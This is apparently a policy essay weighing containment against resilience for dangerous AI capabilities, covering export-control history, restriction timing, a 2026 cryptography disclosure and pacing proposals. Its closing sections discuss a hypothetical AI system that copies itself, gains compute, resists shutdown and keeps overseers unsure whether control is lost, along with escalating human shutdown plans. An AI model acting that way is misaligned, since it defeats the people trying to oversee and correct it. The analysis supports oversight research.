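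The US rules on exporting encryption also affected Americans. Many companies couldn't afford to make two versions of a product, so they sold the one with weak encryption at home as well. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as an export. The Justice Department investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for three years because his free encryption program had reached users abroad. Officials let the engineer Phil Karn export a book of encryption code, but not a disk containing the same code.

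The US government removed most of its export controls on encryption in stages between 1996 and January 2000. By mid-1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products, which were on average about as good as American ones. The controls were therefore costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from criminals. Programmers were arguing in court that code was speech, and 258 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the rules.

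*A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the export controls on encryption as increasingly ineffective by the early 1990s, so the government kept them for years after they had begun to fail. The controls still put users at risk in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force some browsers to use the weak keys companies had created for export in the 1990s, and then steal passwords.

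The controls' financial cost is harder to estimate. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted in 1998 that American losses would reach $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the government lifted most of the controls within two, so nobody could test the prediction. New America says that ending the controls did much to start the internet economy, but Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had challenged them in court, pointed out on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999.

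Containment is more practical for AI than for encryption, at least for a while. One programmer could write a good encryption program, whereas training a leading model takes a large data centre. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends controls on training compute, on the requests that hosted models will answer, and on who can access those models through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get around all three than one or two. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, AI becomes much more like encryption.

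Encryption mainly protects people. A criminal can use it to hide messages, or to lock a hospital's files after a break-in, but needs something else, such as a model like Mythos, to find a way in. The purpose of the restriction also matters. The American government wanted to keep reading foreign messages for as long as possible, so the spread of encryption defeated its aim. A temporary restriction on an AI model can still succeed if defenders fix enough flaws before the capability spreads.

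### What resilience requires

Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but the institutions that attackers might target have to pay instead. Suppose a company earns $100 million by releasing a model that also makes attacks easier, and its users gain another $200 million. If 10,000 hospitals, utilities and local councils each have to spend $50,000 more on security, the total cost is $500 million. Society is $200 million worse off, but the company still has a financial incentive to release the model. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality.

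The spending also requires public bodies that can organise it. A legislature has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to warn thousands of local organisations and help them respond. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this, after decades of adding procedures and people who can block a decision. They think this partly explains the appeal of containment, because a president can restrict a few companies without waiting for Congress.

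That admission seriously weakens their position. If a government can't organise good defences, telling it to choose resilience over containment won't protect anyone. Businesses and charities can do some of the work, as RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* suggests, but they can neither require a hospital to replace old equipment nor pay for the replacement. Containment needs capable officials too, though fewer of them.

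Protection will also arrive unevenly. A large technology company can assign its own engineers to a new threat immediately, while a school or a rural hospital may wait years for money. Attackers can choose the weakest targets, so better defences at rich institutions may shift more attacks to poor ones.

Under a resilience approach, people will suffer harm while defences improve, and the lessons from that harm will make later users safer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the early internet as a successful adaptation, because better browsers, operating systems and patching eventually made computers safer. Before that, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines, and worms caused billions of dollars of damage.

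Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that many AI incidents too small to count as national catastrophes could together be very costly. For example, a thousand incidents costing $5 million each would cost $5 billion. Jackson is mostly concerned with accidents, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. He sees resilience as an investment, because a country that loses less to such incidents could eventually gain more from AI than a rival that developed it first, though the gains and losses may still go to different people.

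### Should developers pay?

Strict liability can move the cost back to developers by making a company pay for harm its product causes, even if the company was careful. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends it for some kinds of AI harm, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses. An insurer would charge more for a riskier model, so the developer would have a reason to make it safer before anything went wrong. Insurance can't cover the largest catastrophes, so the paper also recommends that courts award larger punitive damages.

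The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and makes their developers strictly liable as manufacturers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The United States has no comparable federal law.

However, liability works badly for these attacks. A hospital would have to show that a particular model helped the attackers, who may have run an open-weight model on their own computers and left no record of it. If they used several models, a court would have to decide how much each one contributed. The developer might also be abroad, or have too little money to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor add that fear of lawsuits could discourage useful development.

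Governments could use a levy on large developers to fund security for hospitals, utilities and open-source software, without having to prove which model caused which attack. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size, unless the rate depended on how dangerous its models were. A national levy would also miss foreign companies that publish their models for free.

### The case for unusual measures

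Defenders of restriction reply that AI may be dangerous enough to justify these costs. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far. But he takes seriously the possibility that AI, unlike earlier technologies, will soon improve itself, with models building better models. He cites an estimate by Anthropic's Jack Clark that this has a 60% chance of happening by 2028.

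Thompson also argues that dangerous abilities can emerge without a developer expecting them. A government that waited for proof of harm might act too late. In a passage that Kapoor and Narayanan quote, he describes a technology that "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market. He does not specify the regulations, so his argument supports the power to restrict a model better than it supports any particular restriction.

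Many experts share Thompson's worry. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends. Narayanan and Kapoor think policy should not be based on such figures, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. But the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is small.

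The two sides also disagree about whether AI hacking is new. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they ended up mainly helping defenders. This is a good precedent for finding flaws, but a weaker one for models that can also write an exploit and carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network.

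Even if unusual measures are justified, governments may not be able to adopt them. In a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used the Delphi method to question 24 US-based experts over three rounds about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and they were more sceptical about feasibility at the end than at the start.

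The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising measures. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

The panel answered in January and February 2025, more than a year before Mythos, so its views may be out of date. As the experts expected, Congress has still not passed a comprehensive law, but the executive branch has since shown that it can block a model by itself. The study also concerned incentives for AI developers, so it doesn't show whether governments would find it easier to improve the defences of hospitals and utilities.

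### How each approach fails

Containment can fail in a day if a cheaper training method, a stolen file or one foreign release gives everyone the restricted capability. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to a dam breaking. The damage would be worst where institutions had treated the restriction as a reason to put off fixing their own weaknesses. After a public release, defenders at least know that they face the danger, but they may not find out about a theft.

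Failures of resilience are usually less visible than failures of containment. A hospital's backups don't work, a water company misses a patch, or a stockpile of masks expires. People may not notice until an attack, and even then each failure can look like one organisation's bad luck.

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospitals. If it relies on a restriction, there is a 10% chance that the restriction collapses this year and leaves all 1,000 open to attack. If it has no restriction, one hospital in ten has a serious gap in its defences. On average, 100 hospitals are vulnerable either way. But with the restriction, usually none are vulnerable and occasionally all 1,000 are, in which case no hospital could rely on its neighbours to take its patients. Without it, about 100 are vulnerable every year, and they will often be the same poor hospitals.

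For cyberattacks on separate hospitals, scattered failures are easier to survive than the collapse of a restriction. But a disease outbreak that starts in one badly prepared place can spread to all the others, so a hundred small gaps in detecting pathogens could be as dangerous as that collapse.

Exercises can uncover failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. A government that relies on containment needs them as much as one that relies on resilience, and could begin by asking every hospital and utility what it would do if a restricted model appeared online tomorrow.

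## How should restriction and defence be combined?

A temporary restriction is justified only if defenders finish useful work before it ends. The time they have is Toner's adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available.

Uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with a dangerous task, can make the buffer start earlier by improving forecasts, and restriction makes it end later.

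Toner proposes using the buffer to teach critical infrastructure operators what attacks to expect and to plan for recovery across the whole economy. Toner presents these ideas as a non-specialist's sketch, but they show that the work goes far beyond using a good model to find flaws.

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work, because the buffer may be too short or the changes too hard to make in time. Toner is most pessimistic about a few years in which several new kinds of misuse arrive together, along with economic disruption and political turmoil, because the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all of them.

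### A timing example

Suppose a restriction keeps a hacking model from attackers for *T* months, and defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* months. The share still exposed when the restriction ends is

(1/2)^(*T*/*h*)

The table compares four plans, using assumed figures.

| Plan | Restriction (*T*) | Time to fix half (*h*) | Still exposed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 6 months | 3 months | 25% |
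| Longer restriction | 9 months | 3 months | 12.5% |
| Faster repairs | 6 months | 1.5 months | 6.25% |
| Longer restriction that slows repairs | 9 months | 4.5 months | 25% |

Only the ratio of *T* to *h* matters, so doubling the speed of repair helps as much as doubling the length of the restriction. In the last plan, everyone puts up with the restriction for three more months without any gain, because it shuts out some of the defenders who would have used the model to find and fix flaws.

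A slow start also leaves more systems exposed. If defenders need two of the six months to find staff and work out which systems they have, only four months are left for repairs, and about 40% of systems are still exposed at the end. Defenders could do much of that preparation before the model exists, so forecasting is valuable even when nobody knows which flaws a model will find.

Some old machines can't be patched. If they make up 10% of all systems, the original plan leaves 32.5% of systems exposed, and no restriction, however long, would bring that figure below 10%. The owners of these machines need to isolate them from the network or replace them.

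The nine-month plans may not be possible, since recent open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about two to seven months. If half the remaining vulnerable systems are fixed every three months, 63% are still exposed after a two-month lag and 20% after a seven-month lag. But defenders can speed up repairs whatever other developers do.

### Designing a temporary restriction

Early access should start with the makers of widely used software, as it did with Mythos Preview. Adding more defenders speeds up repairs but increases the risk that the model will leak. EM360Tech reports that organisations joining Project Glasswing in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Such requirements reduce the risk of a leak but may exclude the organisations that most need help.

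Extending the example shows how to weigh faster fixes against a greater risk of a leak. Suppose a nine-month restriction with a few partners never leaks and leaves 25% of systems exposed, as in the last plan. Admitting more partners cuts the time to fix half the vulnerable systems to three months, so only 12.5% are still exposed after nine months. But it also creates a 20% chance of a leak after three months, when half the systems are still vulnerable. The average exposure when attackers get the model is then 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 20%. Wider access therefore leaves fewer systems exposed on average, as long as the chance of a leak is below one in three.

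A developer also has to decide what will end the restriction. In June, Anthropic said it needed stronger safeguards against misuse before it could release Mythos-level abilities more widely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. Waiting for better classifiers is reasonable for a model that Anthropic hosts, but they could be ready before or after hospitals have installed their patches.

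It would be better to end a restriction meant to protect hospitals once repairs are made, for example when operators have patched 90% of critical systems. The restriction would also need a final date, since operators may never reach the target. It would need a rule for ending early if somebody publishes an equivalent model, because it would then mostly keep the restricted model from defenders who follow the rules.

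The developer knows most about the model, but it has a commercial interest in the decision and can't bind its rivals. A government can bind them, but it may act abruptly, as with the order that shut down Fable 5 in June. Amodei wants officials to have the power to block models through a well-defined administrative process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. Officials could still publish their reasons and let each restriction lapse unless they renew it.

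Defenders need a list of tasks, with a deadline and somebody responsible for each, because a goal like "better security" is too vague to check. A plan for a payment system might require the software company to release a patch by the second month, banks to install it by the fourth, and every bank to have practised restoring its records by the sixth. If the patch is late, the regulator has four months to act.

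### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced these decisions again in late 2026, this time about a discovery rather than a model. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed, and no ordinary software patch can remove them.

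The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The defence is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics and, according to the companies, don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but will now finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. NIST (2026) has told other organisations to speed up too, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

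This is a good example of how forecasting lengthens a buffer. Cryptographers had prepared the new standards because they expected quantum computers to break the old ones. According to a joint statement on 2 December from the NSA and two other US government bodies, President Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the move to the new standards. If nobody had foreseen the quantum threat, defenders would have had no replacement ready to install when the warning came in December.

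The companies' deadline is less than seven months away, which is close to the top of AISI's range for how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. Rivals may catch up faster or slower in finding mathematical weaknesses, and without the dates of discovery, outsiders can't tell how much of that time has already passed. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third could too. The US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the companies agree that the public is in no immediate danger.

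Delay in moving to new cryptography would do harm even if the attack methods stayed perfectly secret. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. Patching a computer protects it against the flaw from then on, but moving to new cryptography doesn't protect messages that have already been recorded. A recorded message that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if the attack stays out of reach for that long. Each month of delay therefore adds more messages that attackers may eventually read.

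#### What should the companies keep secret?

Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that secrecy makes defenders' work harder. The government hasn't named the affected cryptographic methods, and Soghoian understands that the experts who know have promised to keep quiet, so others have had to guess. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods protecting web traffic, are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

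An administrator with a small team can't tell from this which systems to move first. Naming the affected methods would help, though it would also tell attackers where to look. Attackers already have a good idea from public guesses, so secrecy probably protects less than it did a week ago. Publishing the attack itself would be much more dangerous. The companies and the government could name the methods now and withhold the attack until critical systems have moved.

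Organisations could also rush for fear of missing something. Soghoian compares the likely result to fixing the Y2K bug without the years of planning and testing, and warns that a hurried change can take down important systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the episode has made agility, the ability to swap one method for another, the real test of readiness. An organisation that builds this ability now can also move faster after the next discovery.

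Who decides matters more here than it did for Mythos, because the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, may benefit from delay. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds, but Soghoian says the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the national security agencies to take part in such decisions. That would be sensible here too, since the companies have set no date for ending the secrecy.

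### Amodei's waiting period

Restrictions can also aim to slow the development of AI itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that a company that has trained a significantly more capable model would be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and that a government agency could make the wait much longer.

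The rule is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening in the process or understanding it. The rule limits what a company does with its own model. It wouldn't stop the company from selling the model or a rival from matching it, so it would do little to keep an existing hacking ability from attackers.

Slowing AI progress could give defenders more time to prepare for a danger that people foresee but no model yet poses, because it would delay the danger. A company could also give defenders a model before releasing it more widely. If they fixed half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, they would fix about 37% in 60 days and 50% in 90 days.

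The wait would probably slow AI development only slightly. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's forecasting model and estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

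Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026) considers it hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate today's from the most dangerous ones. On that assumption, the waits would total 84 days.

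The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well hurt Anthropic, but Lifland's modelling suggests that it would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". None of these measures would gain nearly that much time unless the agency greatly extends the wait.

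### How the right mix depends on the risk

The timing example suits cyberattacks best, because each repair protects a system and most victims can recover. It doesn't suit other risks as well.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of control of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the extra time | Find and patch flaws | Control materials; build up detection and stockpiles | Learn how to make such systems safe |
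| Value of half-finished work | High, since each repaired system is safer | Lower, since an attacker needs only one unscreened supplier | Unknown |
| What can help once the capability exists | Patches, isolation and backups | DNA screening, masks and vaccines | Shutting the system down and removing its copies |
| Chance to learn from failure | Usually good | Poor if the first outbreak is severe | Possibly none |

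Biological defences take longer to build, so a restriction has to last longer to be equally useful. According to Toner, the buffer for known pathogens had begun by 2025, but the new American rules on DNA orders won't take full effect until October 2027. Open-weight models could be much more capable by then. A government should therefore start on biological defences when it first foresees a danger and use restrictions to cover as much of the wait as it can.

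Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely hard or impossible. Toner doesn't extend the argument for adaptation to this danger. People have long dealt with new technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, and have usually adapted, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Trusted access doesn't solve the problem either, because a system that acts against its users is dangerous even if every user is trustworthy.

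#### Why Barnett would prevent the training

Barnett would stop companies from training catastrophically dangerous models. He includes weaker models that could speed up AI research enough to produce a dangerous successor. He doubts that governments could control who runs such a model once it exists or confirm that it had been deleted, partly because the developer could secretly keep a copy much more easily than an outside thief could steal one.

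The worst case is a model that can obtain computing power, copy itself and adapt to attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on extreme responses, including shutting down the internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Even these might fail, for example because some data centres are shielded.

It is hard to know which training runs to stop. Barnett acknowledges that nobody can predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so a ban strict enough to stop dangerous models would stop many harmless ones too. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research and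 development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If Lifland is right about the time needed, neither a buffer of months nor a 90-day wait would be enough.

#### What incident response adds

Some researchers are planning for what to do if prevention fails. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists. In an accident, many AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people could follow. Automatic circuit-breakers could stop this, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Companies and governments can install them now with fairly little political difficulty.

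A system that resists can adapt to each response, so Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly drastic steps. Officials might begin by isolating certain computers, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the most extreme case cut off power, despite terrible harm to the public. They would then have to remove the system before restoring service, because copies hidden on other devices could restart it.

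Resilience serves a different purpose here than it does against hackers. It would make leaders more willing to order an emergency shutdown, because stores of food and medicine, along with backup power, would make the shutdown less deadly. Gruetzemacher also wants physical controls that no software can override, such as a switch that lets people shut down power supplies by hand. These could make it possible to regain control when it would otherwise have been impossible, though doing so would still cause great harm.

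The plan is a framework and includes no tests of whether any of these measures would stop a capable system. It also doesn't explain how anyone would detect and confirm a loss of control. This is a serious gap, because few leaders would cut off a country's electricity in response to an alarm that might be false, and a system that resisted would have strong reason to keep them unsure.
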